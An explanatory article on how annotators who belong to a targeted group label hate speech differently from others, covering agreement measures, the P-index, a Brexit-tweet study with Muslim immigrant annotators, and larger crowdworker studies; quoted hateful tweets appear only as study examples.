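# How annotators' group membership shapes hate speech labels

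## How hate speech labels are made and why annotators disagree

Hate speech is language that attacks or disparages people because of a group they belong to, such as an ethnicity, a religion, a nationality or a gender. Social media companies and researchers find it with software that learns from examples. These examples come from hate speech datasets, which are collections of posts, mostly from social media, that people called annotators have given labels like "hateful" or "not hateful". Annotators disagree a good deal, partly because people who belong to the group a post attacks (target-group annotators) often label it differently from people who do not (control-group annotators).

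### From posts to a gold label

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) recorded how the makers of 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages built them. A small British project is a good example of the process from start to finish. In *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, Vidgen and Yasseri (2018) built a classifier for anti-Muslim tweets.

Researchers first collect posts to label. Hateful posts are rare in most places online, so a random sample would contain very few, and researchers search for likely words instead. They used keywords or hashtags to collect posts for 73 of the 135 datasets. Vidgen and Yasseri took 4,000 tweets from a pool built around followers of British political parties and far-right accounts, and found 1,000 of them by searching for "Muslims" and "Islam". This method mostly leaves out hostility that uses none of the chosen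 words.

The next step is to write the guidelines, which tell annotators what to count as hateful. Vidgen and Yasseri revised theirs over two trial rounds of 200 tweets each. By contrast, 23 of the datasets in the survey have no definition of hate speech, and 71 borrow one from earlier work.

The researchers then recruit annotators, who may be specialists, students, volunteers or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform). Vidgen and Yasseri used three experts in British politics and the study of prejudice. The makers of 78 of the 135 datasets report nothing about who their annotators were, so nobody can check whether group membership affected those labels.

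Most teams then merge the labels for each post into one gold label, which *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) describes as a single annotation that represents the correct answer. A simple majority vote decides the label in 48 datasets. In 27 the makers bring in extra annotators, in eight they hold a meeting, and in nine they discard the disputed posts. Vidgen and Yasseri used a majority vote, which labelled 3,106 tweets as not Islamophobic, 484 as weakly Islamophobic and 410 as strongly Islamophobic. When three annotators vote on each post, a lone annotator from the target group can't decide the label unless one of the other two agrees.

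Finally, the researchers train a classifier, a program that adjusts itself until its output matches the gold labels as closely as it can, and then labels new posts. Vidgen and Yasseri trained theirs on a balanced set of 1,341 tweets and tested it on 300 unseen ones. The same three experts labelled the test tweets, so the classifier's accuracy of 77% is how often it matched their majority label.

### Five sources of disagreement

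*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, groups the causes of annotator disagreement into those that lie in the data, the task and the annotator. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on online toxicity, adds "true" randomness. It helps to distinguish five causes when studying group membership: carelessness, ambiguous text, unclear definitions, individual severity, and systematic differences between groups.

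In the invented table below, three Muslim annotators (T1 to T3) and three non-Muslim annotators (C1 to C3) label seven posts as hateful (H) or not hateful (N).

| Post | T1 | T2 | T3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | Main cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open call to attack Muslims | H | H | H | H | N | H | Carelessness (C2) |
| 2. Slur, with no sign of who is speaking | N | H | H | N | H | N | Ambiguous text |
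| 3. Crude insult to one named imam | H | N | H | H | N | N | Unclear definition |
| 4. Crude insult to one Muslim politician | H | N | H | H | N | N | Unclear definition |
| 5. Complaint about a late train | N | N | H | N | N | N | Individual severity (T3) |
| 6. Call to end immigration from Muslim countries | H | H | H | N | N | N | Group difference |
| 7. Remark that mosques change a town's character | H | H | H | N | N | N | Group difference |

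Five of the seven posts have the same tally, three votes against three. Only the arrangement of the votes separates them.

C2's label on post 1 is a slip, and C2 would probably label the post differently on seeing it again. Slips are common. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. That much noise makes differences between groups harder to detect, though some of the inconsistency may reflect real doubt about a hard item.

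Post 2 lacks the information annotators need to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which the group it targets has adopted for its own use. Whether the post is hateful depends on who wrote it. The annotators have to guess, and in both groups some members guess that it is hateful and others that it isn't.

Annotators disagree on posts 3 and 4 because the guidelines don't say whether an insult to one person counts as an attack on the group. T1 and C1 treat it as one in both posts, while T2, C2 and C3 don't. Adding one sentence to the guidelines would fix this. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that managers often mistake this kind of disagreement for annotator error. They cite a study of managers who refused to pay large numbers of annotators because of low agreement, when the instructions or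 the data were more likely at fault.

T3 labels every post hateful, including the one about the late train. This reflects severity, a personal threshold that doesn't depend on the post. Severity is easy to mistake for a group effect. If T3 had been the only Muslim annotator, the table would have seemed to show that Muslims label every post hateful.

Posts 6 and 7 show a different kind of disagreement, in which each group agrees within itself and opposes the other. T1 and T2, who are not severe elsewhere, side with T3. New annotators from the same two groups should reproduce the split. Adding annotators tends to average out slips, but it makes this pattern clearer. The gold label also depends on who is recruited, since four non-Muslims and two Muslims would make post 6 "not hateful", while four Muslims and two non-Muslims would make it "hateful".

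In real data, these causes mix. Xu and Jurgens point out that different groups can read an ambiguous sentence differently, so ambiguity and group difference show up together. They also caution that a group's average does not predict what any one member will do. Still, the labels on disputed posts are not purely random. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that posts with low agreement help to train offensive-language classifiers, which random labels would not do.

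### What kappa and alpha measure

Two annotators who label by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so the raw percentage of agreement flatters everybody. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, takes the agreement they reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

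A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would give.

In an invented example, a Muslim and a non-Muslim annotator label ten posts. Both call three posts hateful and three not hateful, and only the Muslim annotator calls the remaining four hateful. Observed agreement is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. The Muslim annotator labels 70% of the posts hateful and the non-Muslim annotator 30%, so by chance they would both say "hateful" for 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of posts and both say "not hateful" for 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Chance agreement is therefore 0.42, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31.

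Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators by counting how many pairs agree on each post. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) define Krippendorff's alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and note that it works with any number of annotators and answer options. It can also be calculated when labels are missing, which is useful when each annotator sees only some of the posts.

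If three Muslim annotators all answer as the first one did, and three non-Muslims all answer as the second did, kappa is 1 within each group. Across all six, every pair agrees on six posts, but only 6 of the 15 pairs agree on each of the other four. Average agreement is 0.76, chance agreement is 0.5 (because half of all the labels are "hateful"), and Fleiss' kappa is 0.52. A researcher who saw only the overall kappa would conclude that the six annotators agreed moderately well.

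Worse, the number would be the same if there were no groups and each of the four disputed posts had produced a different three-against-three split. Fleiss' kappa depends on how many annotators chose each label on each post, not on which annotators chose it.

The remedy is to compute agreement within and between groups separately. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide agreement within groups by agreement between them. A ratio above 1 is a sign of a shared group perspective, and on the ten invented posts it would be 1 / 0.31, a little over 3. *Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) instead scores each post separately, using Brexit tweets that Muslim immigrants and a control group both labelled. Its polarization index, or P-index, multiplies the average agreement inside the groups by the disagreement across all annotators. Posts 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in the table above all have a three-three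 vote, but posts 6 and 7 score 1, the maximum, while posts 2, 3 and 4 score about 0.11.

Comparing groups of annotators can miss some disagreements and fail to fully explain others. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) use simulated ratings to show that if two groups split in opposite directions on two comments, pooling the comments hides the pattern. In two real datasets with about five annotators per comment, they also found polarized comments where no possible division of the annotators fully explained the split.

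### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

A low kappa may indicate a problem with the labels or a real difference of opinion, depending on what the annotators were supposed to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. Prescriptive guidelines ask annotators to apply one definition regardless of their own views, which produces the kind of labels a platform needs to enforce its content policy. Descriptive guidelines ask for each annotator's own judgement, as a survey does. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in itself, but they criticise most dataset makers for choosing neither, which leaves them with labels that don't capture a clear range of opinion or follow a consistent rule.

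To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group read "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group read "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
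|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

As the last row shows, annotators disagreed about as much with a short definition as with none, and largely over the same posts, so they were apparently relying on their own views. Many datasets were labeled using instructions no more detailed than that.

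High agreement under detailed guidelines also has a limited meaning, because it shows that annotators can follow a rule but not that the rule is a good one. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether the measurement would come out the same again) from validity (whether it captures what it is meant to capture). Annotators can agree perfectly on a mistaken reading. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing the guidelines risks disregarding minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it, so prescriptive guidelines may only move the group difference from the labelling to the drafting.

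Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on a subjective task can all be legitimate, and that dataset makers should keep them instead of merging them into one. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) proposes it as an alternative to the majority-vote gold standard. In its weak form, researchers gather several labels but still merge them at the end. In its strong form, they keep every label from training through evaluation, as *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) explains.

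Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that hate speech is not subjective in this sense. They hold that offence is personal but that hate depends on stereotypes shared across a culture, so an annotator who doesn't recognise the stereotype misses the hate. On their view, posts 6 and 7 in the table may have a correct label, and the question becomes whose label should count.

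### Xenophobic and Islamophobic posts

Xenophobic content expresses hostility to foreigners, immigrants or people whom the writer treats as foreign. Vidgen and Yasseri, adapting a widely cited definition, define Islamophobic content as anything that expresses indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims. The word "indiscriminate" is meant to leave room for criticism of a doctrine or a government, but annotators have to decide when criticism has become indiscriminate.

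That is hard because hostility to a people can take the form of a comment on policy or religion. *POLAR* (2025), a dataset labelled for polarization rather than hate speech, includes a post that asks whether readers agree that new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote. The post contains no slur and names no group, and the annotators could not agree on it. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe prejudice that is presented as biology and "benevolent" prejudice that sounds like praise, such as the stereotype that Asians are high achievers. They expect annotators to overlook the benevolent kind in particular.

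Vidgen and Yasseri separated strong Islamophobia, which is explicit negativity about all Muslims, from weak Islamophobia, such as a remark that Muslims are "different" or a news item shared to stress that an attacker was Muslim. Their three experts agreed less on the weak category, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.737 compared with 0.907 on the strong one. The classifier also made errors on the weak category. Of 100 tweets it marked as weakly Islamophobic, a majority of the experts judged 22 not Islamophobic at all. The experts had shared guidelines and two rounds of practice, so annotators with less preparation would probably differ more. Disagreements about coded language may well follow group lines because, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos note, sometimes only members of the targeted minority recognize it.

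## Muslim immigrants and a control group label the same Brexit tweets

Akhtar and colleagues had three Muslim immigrants and a control group of three people from outside the targeted groups label tweets about Brexit. All six labeled the same 1,120 tweets, so differences between the groups' labels can't be due to differences in the posts. The immigrants labeled tweets as hateful about four times as often as the control group, but the reason is harder to determine with only six annotators.

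### Choosing the tweets

Akhtar and colleagues used three lists of keywords to search about 5 million tweets with the hashtag #Brexit. Other researchers had collected the tweets between 22 and 30 June 2016, around the referendum of 23 June, to study which side people took. The immigration list had words like "migrant", "refugee" and "foreigner". The Islamophobia list mixed neutral words ("Muslim", "Quran") with "terrorist", "jihadi" and some insults. The xenophobia list was the most hostile, with "deport", "illegals", "rapefugee" and slurs for Pakistanis and black people.

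Most of the collected tweets were repeats. The counts after cleaning come from Akhtar's doctoral thesis on the same data, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*.

| Keyword list | Tweets found | Left without duplicates and retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 53,824 | 13,527 |
| Islamophobia | 17,222 | 2,766 |
| Xenophobia | 4,585 | 1,119 |

The 1,120 tweets are a random selection from this material.

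Akhtar and colleagues also considered searching for "racist" and "racism", which were very common in the collection. They decided against it because most of those tweets accused British people of racism, and some of them abused Leave voters. That choice makes sense for a dataset about hostility to immigrants, but it also left out many of the posts that attacked people closer to the control group. The study therefore can't show whether the control group would have been the stricter one if its own side had been under attack.

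### Six annotators and four questions

The three target-group annotators, all of Muslim background, were first- or second-generation immigrants and students who had come to Europe and the UK from developing countries. The three control-group annotators were researchers with a "western background" and experience of linguistic annotation. All six were volunteers, and each group included men and women. The dataset card for *BREXIT*, the public dataset that lists each annotator's labels separately, describes the target annotators more narrowly as Muslim immigrants living in the UK. It describes the control group only as people not directly targeted by the content.

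Each annotator answered yes or no to four questions about every tweet. The guidelines, which Akhtar prints in the thesis, are an English adaptation of an Italian scheme. They define the four labels roughly as follows:

- Hate speech is directed at immigrants or Muslims as such, and its writer means to spread, incite, promote or justify hatred or violence against them.
- Aggressiveness is about physical harm, and includes support for discriminatory policies as well as threats.
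- Offensiveness is about emotional or psychological harm, such as ridicule or serious insults.
- A stereotype is a mostly untrue belief about the group that is common in society.

Under these rules, a vicious tweet about someone who is neither an immigrant nor a Muslim can be labeled offensive but never hate speech.

These guidelines are prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, and the annotators also had training in them. But the hate speech rule contradicts itself. After a list of the elements of hate speech, annotators are supposed to answer "yes" when there is "single or joint presence" of them, so one element is enough. But they are also supposed to answer "no" if even one is missing, so all of them are necessary. A tweet that complains about Muslims without any clear intention to stir up hatred is hateful by the first instruction but not the second, so two careful annotators could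 both follow the guidelines and still disagree about it.

### The hate speech labels

Fleiss' kappa for hate speech was 0.35 across all six annotators, 0.43 within the control group and 0.58 within the target group. Pairwise agreement shows the division between the groups more clearly. C1 to C3 are the real control annotators, and T1 to T3 are the real target annotators.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | C1 | C2 |
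|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.66 | | | | |
| T3 | 0.56 | 0.52 | | | |
| C1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 | | |
| C2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.41 | |
| C3 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Every pair of annotators from the same group agreed more than any pair from different groups. The lowest agreement within a group was 0.41, and the highest across groups was 0.28.

Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, a competition that first distributed the dataset, report that all six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets. They labeled nearly all of these "not hateful" and only 13 "hateful". The groups split completely on 62 tweets, or 5.5% of the total, and every time the three target annotators said "hateful" and the three control annotators said "not hateful".

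Akhtar reports that the target group labeled 20.5% of the tweets hateful and that the rate across all six annotators was 12.9%, which puts the control group at about 5.3%. A typical target annotator therefore called about 230 tweets hateful, and a typical control annotator about 60.

This gap in rates accounts for much of the other figures. Suppose a target annotator called 20.5% of tweets hateful, a control annotator called 5.3% hateful, and the target annotator's list included every tweet on the control annotator's. They would still disagree on 15.2% of tweets. Observed agreement would be 0.848 and chance agreement 0.764, giving a kappa of 0.36, the highest possible at those rates. The real cross-group pairs averaged 0.24. That average implies that a typical target annotator agreed with about three-quarters of the hateful labels that a typical control annotator gave. The groups therefore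 disagreed mostly about the many additional tweets that target annotators called hateful.

This also makes the 62-to-0 result look less surprising. The control group's low rate and internal kappa imply that its three members unanimously labeled fewer than 30 tweets as hateful. The whole target group agreed with them on 13 of those, which leaves fewer than 20 tweets where a reverse split was possible.

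The target annotators had a higher kappa than the control group (0.58 against 0.43), but the rates and kappas together imply that two target annotators gave the same answer on only about 86% of tweets, compared with about 94% for two control annotators. When a label is rare, two annotators agree on most posts by chance, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa. The target group has the higher kappa because its members agreed more often about which tweets were hateful, which is harder to agree on.

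### Calculating the P-index

To find the tweets that divided the groups, Akhtar and colleagues ranked them by the P-index. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019), in *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, had introduced this score two years earlier. It rests on a simple measure of agreement, a, for any set of n yes-or-no labels. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the labels are from an even split, and dividing it by n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

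chi-squared = (number of yes − number of no)² / n

a = chi-squared / n

An even split gives 0 and a unanimous set gives 1. In symbols, the P-index of a tweet is then:

P = ½ × [a(target) + a(control)] × [1 − a(all six)]

The 2021 paper and the thesis both print a different formula for a: 1 minus chi-squared over the number of annotators. This must be a mistake, because it would give a unanimous group an agreement of 0 and a complete split between the groups a P-index of 0 instead of 1. The worked examples in both texts use chi-squared over the number of labels in the set, without the "1 minus", and so do the calculations here.

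One tweet in the dataset refers to a "raping murdering savage refugee terrorist". All three target annotators called it hateful, and none of the three control annotators did. Each group is unanimous, so a is 1 for both. The six labels split evenly, so a is 0 for the whole set. P is therefore 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the maximum.

Akhtar and colleagues give the tweet "Boost UK exports, deport Anna Soubry, apparently" as the closest they found to a split in the reverse direction. Soubry was a Conservative MP who had campaigned to stay in the EU. Two of the three control annotators called the tweet hateful, but the third and the whole target group did not. Agreement is 1 in the target group and (2 − 1)² / 9 ≈ 0.11 in the control group, which averages to 0.56. Across all six annotators it is (2 − 4)² / 36 ≈ 0.11, so P is 0.56 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.49.

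An intermediate P-index is hard to interpret. If five annotators agree and one dissents, perhaps by mistake, P is 0.31, nearly three times the score of a three-three vote that divides both groups. The index also has no sign, so it doesn't show which group said "hateful". The average P for hate speech over all 1,120 tweets is 0.14, and the 62 complete splits between the groups contribute about 0.055 of that. The rest, more than half, comes from partial disagreements, many of which may have little to do with the groups.

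In earlier experiments on other datasets, Akhtar and colleagues treated polarized posts as an obstacle to training a classifier, so they duplicated posts with low polarization scores and deleted those that scored 1. The same procedure would have deleted exactly the 62 tweets in the Brexit data that only the Muslim annotators considered hateful.

### Aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotype

The division is clearest for hate speech. It is weaker for offensiveness and mostly disappears for the other two labels.

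| | Hate speech | Aggressiveness | Offensiveness | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a final label of "yes" | 106 | 87 | 206 | 151 |
| Kappa, all six | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Kappa, control group | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Kappa, target group | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, cross-group pairs | 0.20–0.28 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.24–0.38 | 0.12–0.43 |
| Complete splits | 62 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
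| Splits where the target group said "yes" | 62 | 9 | 49 | 7 |
| Average P-index, real groups | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Highest average P-index, any other grouping | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The groups also split completely on whether 50 tweets were offensive, with 49 of those splits in the same direction. Only 13 tweets split the groups completely on both questions, fewer than Akhtar and colleagues expected. On the other 49 of the 62 tweets that split them completely on hate speech, at least one annotator disagreed with their own group about whether the tweet was offensive. One possible reason is that some control annotators found a tweet offensive but not hateful, which the guidelines allow.

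Aggressiveness and stereotype have only 12 complete splits each, and the stereotype splits are close to even, at seven against five. The odd stereotype figures are largely due to one control annotator, C1. C1's kappa was between 0.41 and 0.43 with the three target annotators, compared with 0.37 and 0.23 with the other two control annotators. C1 agreed with the target annotators more than they agreed with one another.

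If the three Muslim annotators just tended to say "yes", they should usually have been the ones saying "yes" when the two groups disagreed, on all four labels. They were on hate speech and offensiveness, but not clearly on stereotype. This counts against a general tendency to say "yes", although 12 tweets is a small sample and the annotators could still be strict about hate speech in particular.

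The last two rows of the table also test a method for grouping annotators whose backgrounds are unknown, as they are in many datasets. In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) proposed trying every way of dividing the annotators in two and keeping the division with the highest average P-index, in the hope that it reflects a shared background. This search would have found the real groups for three of the four Brexit labels but the wrong ones for stereotype, and nobody would have noticed the error without background information.

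### The topics that divided the groups

Akhtar and colleagues read the most polarized tweets to identify their topics. For hate speech, they list a Muslim invasion, Muslims ruling the world, "illegals", stolen jobs, deporting or banning immigrants, terrorism, radical Islam, and rapists. The hashtags #illegals and #rapists appeared in several tweets with the maximum score. The rest of the dataset also covers immigration control, the economy, the vote itself, and ordinary politics, which did not stand out among the polarized tweets.

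The groups disagreed over much the same subjects on the other labels. The few tweets that were polarized on aggressiveness were about Islam and Muslims, such as one that named Islam among "the two biggest evils in the world". Those polarized on offensiveness also mentioned a Muslim caliphate and "savage" refugees, and those polarized on stereotype also included insults for Pakistanis. All this comes from the researchers' own reading, mostly of the about 168 tweets they had set aside for testing classifiers, and they give no counts by topic.

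Akhtar later measured more systematically which words were associated with each group's hateful labels. Words such as "islam", "kill", "deport" and a slur for Pakistanis were associated with them in both groups. For example, both groups considered a demand to "ban Islam and close all mosques" hateful. Words about invasion, terrorists and "radical Islam" were typical only of the target group's hateful labels. So the groups largely agreed about open calls to expel or ban people, but disagreed about tweets that present Muslims or immigrants as a danger, like the complaint about "bloody foreigners coming here & taking our jobs". Akhtar could not identify a meaningful vocabulary distinctive to the control group, but that group had given so few hateful labels that there was little data to search.

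One of Akhtar's examples of a polarized tweet quotes and condemns a customer's racist abuse of a cashier in a London supermarket. Akhtar also lists three tweets that, according to the thesis, two control annotators called hateful and the target group did not. Two of these are sarcastic remarks about loving a jihadi and thanking Angela Merkel. If the reported labels are right, the one-way pattern holds for complete splits but not for every disagreement.

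### What happened to the ties

When all three Muslim immigrants label a tweet one way and all three people in the control group label it the other way, the vote is tied. For the version of the dataset in their competition, Leonardelli and colleagues assigned the gold label at random whenever votes were tied, so the tweets on which the two groups disagreed most sharply got random labels.

Akhtar and colleagues don't say how they resolved ties in their gold standard, which has 106 hateful tweets. Counting all 62 complete splits as hateful, instead of none, makes a large difference to a class of roughly a hundred tweets. The choice affects any classifier trained or tested on the merged labels.

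Leonardelli and colleagues preferred to score systems on "soft" labels, which keep the share of annotators who chose each answer. This avoids breaking ties by coin toss, but a soft label, like Fleiss' kappa, omits who voted for what. A three-to-three split between the two groups therefore looks the same as a random three-to-three split. Telling them apart requires the annotator-level labels and each annotator's group, which are both in the public release.

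### Ten ways to divide six people

The real grouping had the highest average P-index for hate speech, at 0.14 against 0.09 for the next best. But there are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the real grouping would come first one time in ten even if religion and migration had nothing to do with the labels.

More tweets would not improve those odds. With 100,000 tweets, the researchers would know very precisely how these six people differ, but there would still be only ten ways to split them into two groups of three. Predicting in advance that the Muslim annotators would say "hateful" more often would reduce the chance to one in twenty, the lowest possible with three people in each group. The four labels are not four separate tests, because the same people answered all four questions about the same tweets and their habits carried over.

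These six people almost certainly did form two clusters in how they labeled hate speech, because the gap between the pairwise kappas is wide and consistent over more than a thousand tweets. The cause of the split is uncertain, since any other trait that the three target annotators happened to share would produce the same table.

Akhtar reports an earlier pilot, which adds only limited evidence. Three Muslim migrants and three western researchers labelled 119 Brexit tweets, and the results were much like those of the larger study. Kappa for hate speech was 0.35 overall, 0.54 within each group, and between 0.16 and 0.36 for cross-group pairs. The average P-index was 0.18 for the real groups and 0.09 across the other nine ways of grouping the annotators. Akhtar doesn't give separate figures for those nine, so one of them may have scored higher than the real grouping.

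More importantly, Akhtar describes the volunteers in the pilot and the main study in almost the same words. If they were the same six people, the pilot shows that their labels were stable but adds no evidence about Muslims or immigrants in general. The target group's higher internal agreement in the main study, 0.58 against 0.43, is a fragile result, because the two groups' internal agreement was level in the pilot.

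Another result in the thesis makes the control group look less uniform. Akhtar used a clustering program to sort the six annotators without using their group membership. The program reproduced the real groups from their hate speech labels, but when it used the words associated with their hateful labels, it placed one control annotator in the target group. Judging by the agreement figures, this was C1, who had also sided with the target annotators on stereotypes. Akhtar left C1 out of the rest of the analysis and concluded that the clusters confirmed the method. It would be equally fair to conclude that one of the three control annotators reacted to much the same language as the Muslim annotators but had a higher threshold for calling it hate speech.

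### Other differences between the groups

Even if the two groups do differ, the study can't isolate the reason. The target annotators were Muslims with roots in developing countries, and they were immigrants or came from immigrant families. Going by the descriptions, the control annotators were none of these things. They were also researchers, while some of the target annotators were students, so they were probably older, but Akhtar and colleagues don't report ages, native languages or political views. They call the control group "locals" but mention only a western background, so it's unclear how well its members knew British politics.

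The three Muslim immigrants who volunteered may not be typical of their group. Akhtar writes that it was very hard to find educated people from the targeted groups who could take the training, and those who agreed to read more than a thousand Brexit tweets may have cared about the subject more than most.

Annotation experience is the most problematic of these differences because it could explain the gap without regard to who is a target. People who label texts professionally learn to look for every condition in a definition. Because the guidelines contradict themselves, they may have followed the stricter rule, under which a tweet without a clear intention to spread hatred is not hate speech, while the students may have followed the looser one. That alone could produce a large gap in hate speech rates, always in the same direction.

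The guidelines and the examples only partly fit this account. The guidelines count as hate speech descriptions of an ethnic group as a threat to security or a competitor for public resources, and any association of Islam with terrorism or a plan to conquer Europe. These are very close to the topics that divided the groups, so on many of the 62 tweets the target annotators probably gave the label that the written examples support, and the experienced annotators did not. Two of the three control annotators also got the tweet about Anna Soubry wrong. The correct label was "not hateful", because she was neither an immigrant nor a Muslim in the guidelines' sense. The supermarket tweet is a counterexample, since its author was plainly not trying to spread hatred.

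Religion and migration might be easier to separate than the rest. The guidelines treat Muslims and migrants as distinct targets, and the annotators could see which one a tweet was supposed to be about. Akhtar and colleagues don't report results by target, and the public release has no column for it, but the release does include the text of every tweet. Anyone could sort the tweets by keyword and check whether the gap is wider for tweets about Islam than for tweets about European migrants. A difference would show which tweets divide these two groups of three annotators. Finding out which part of their background was responsible would require annotators who are Muslim but not immigrants, and others who are immigrants but not Muslim.

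## Larger comparisons of targeted and non-targeted annotators

The Brexit study had three annotators in each group, and the Muslim immigrants were nearly always stricter. Studies with hundreds of paid crowdworkers have more mixed results. Depending on the group and the question, members of the targeted group call more posts harmful than other people do, or fewer, or about the same number.

### African American, LGBTQ and control raters

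*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

Raters mainly judged whether a comment was toxic, meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. They also marked insults, profanity, threats and "identity attacks", which are negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity. They were not asked how a particular group would take the comment.

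The table compares the control pool's odds of applying each label with those of the other two pools. A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control vs African American pool | Control vs LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

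Most of these differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 0.91 would put the control pool at about 18.5%. The odds ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools disagreed sharply about threats on only about 0.5% of comments. The African American pool was stricter than the control pool on identity attacks but more lenient on insults, so the direction of the difference depended on the question, even with the same annotators and comments.

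A small average difference between pools can hide large disagreements on individual comments that cancel out. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools did so for 12.5%. These disagreements went both ways, though the control pool saw toxicity somewhat more often. Where the control and African American pools differed this much, the control pool rated 7.2% of comments toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. These are apparently shares of all 25,500 comments, since they add up to nearly 12.4%. The corresponding figures for the control and LGBTQ pools were 6.6% and 5.3%.

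Goyal and colleagues' examples suggest why both kinds of disagreement occur. One commenter remarks that a news story failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another complains that people can say what they like about Mexicans, Hispanics and Black people but that the Republican Party "draws the line on white women". All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The control raters apparently missed an insinuation in the first comment and mistook a sarcastic complaint about racism for racism in the second. Four of the five control raters also found toxicity in "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but no LGBTQ rater did. These comments come from the 100 with the largest gaps, so they are not typical.

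Two features of the design probably made the pools look more alike. Candidates had to pass a 50-question test on what counts as toxic and were shown explanations of their wrong answers, so all the raters had learned much the same standard. The odds ratios also cover all 25,500 comments, but for each pool, only a third of the comments mentioned the raters' own group. An African American rater judging a comment about gay marriage, for example, may not be a target-group annotator. Goyal and colleagues don't report separate ratios for comments about the raters' own group, but they released every rating, so other researchers could calculate them.

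### Eight targeted groups in ModelCitizens

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched annotators to posts more closely in *ModelCitizens*. They recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts. Each post received six labels, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people.

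The posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of statements a language model wrote about minorities. Suvarna and colleagues chose 2,520 of them, half scored as toxic in ToxiGen and half as not toxic. The other 4,302 entries in the dataset are the same statements placed in an invented online conversation.

The question began "Based on your opinion" and asked how "toxic, offensive or harmful" the comment was to the group concerned, for example the LGBTQ+ community. Annotators answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. On this measure, the two groups of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

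Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into missed harm, where only the target-group annotators found a post toxic, and amplified harm, where only the control-group annotators did. Both terms imply that the target group's label is the standard. In these terms, all 62 tweets that completely split the Brexit annotators on hate speech were missed harm. Amplified harm was more common overall in ModelCitizens, but the balance varied by group.

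| Targeted group | Alpha, all six annotators | More common error | Disagreement with added context | Labels with added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.32 | Missed harm | Fell | Less toxic |
| Black people | 0.32 | Amplified harm | Fell | More toxic |
| Jewish people | 0.41 | Amplified harm | Rose | Less toxic |
| Latino people | 0.34 | Roughly equal | Rose | Less toxic |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.30 | Amplified harm | Rose | Less toxic |
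| Mexican people | 0.40 | Roughly equal | Rose | Less toxic |
| Muslims | 0.34 | Roughly equal | Rose | More toxic |
| Women | 0.47 | Amplified harm | Rose | More toxic |

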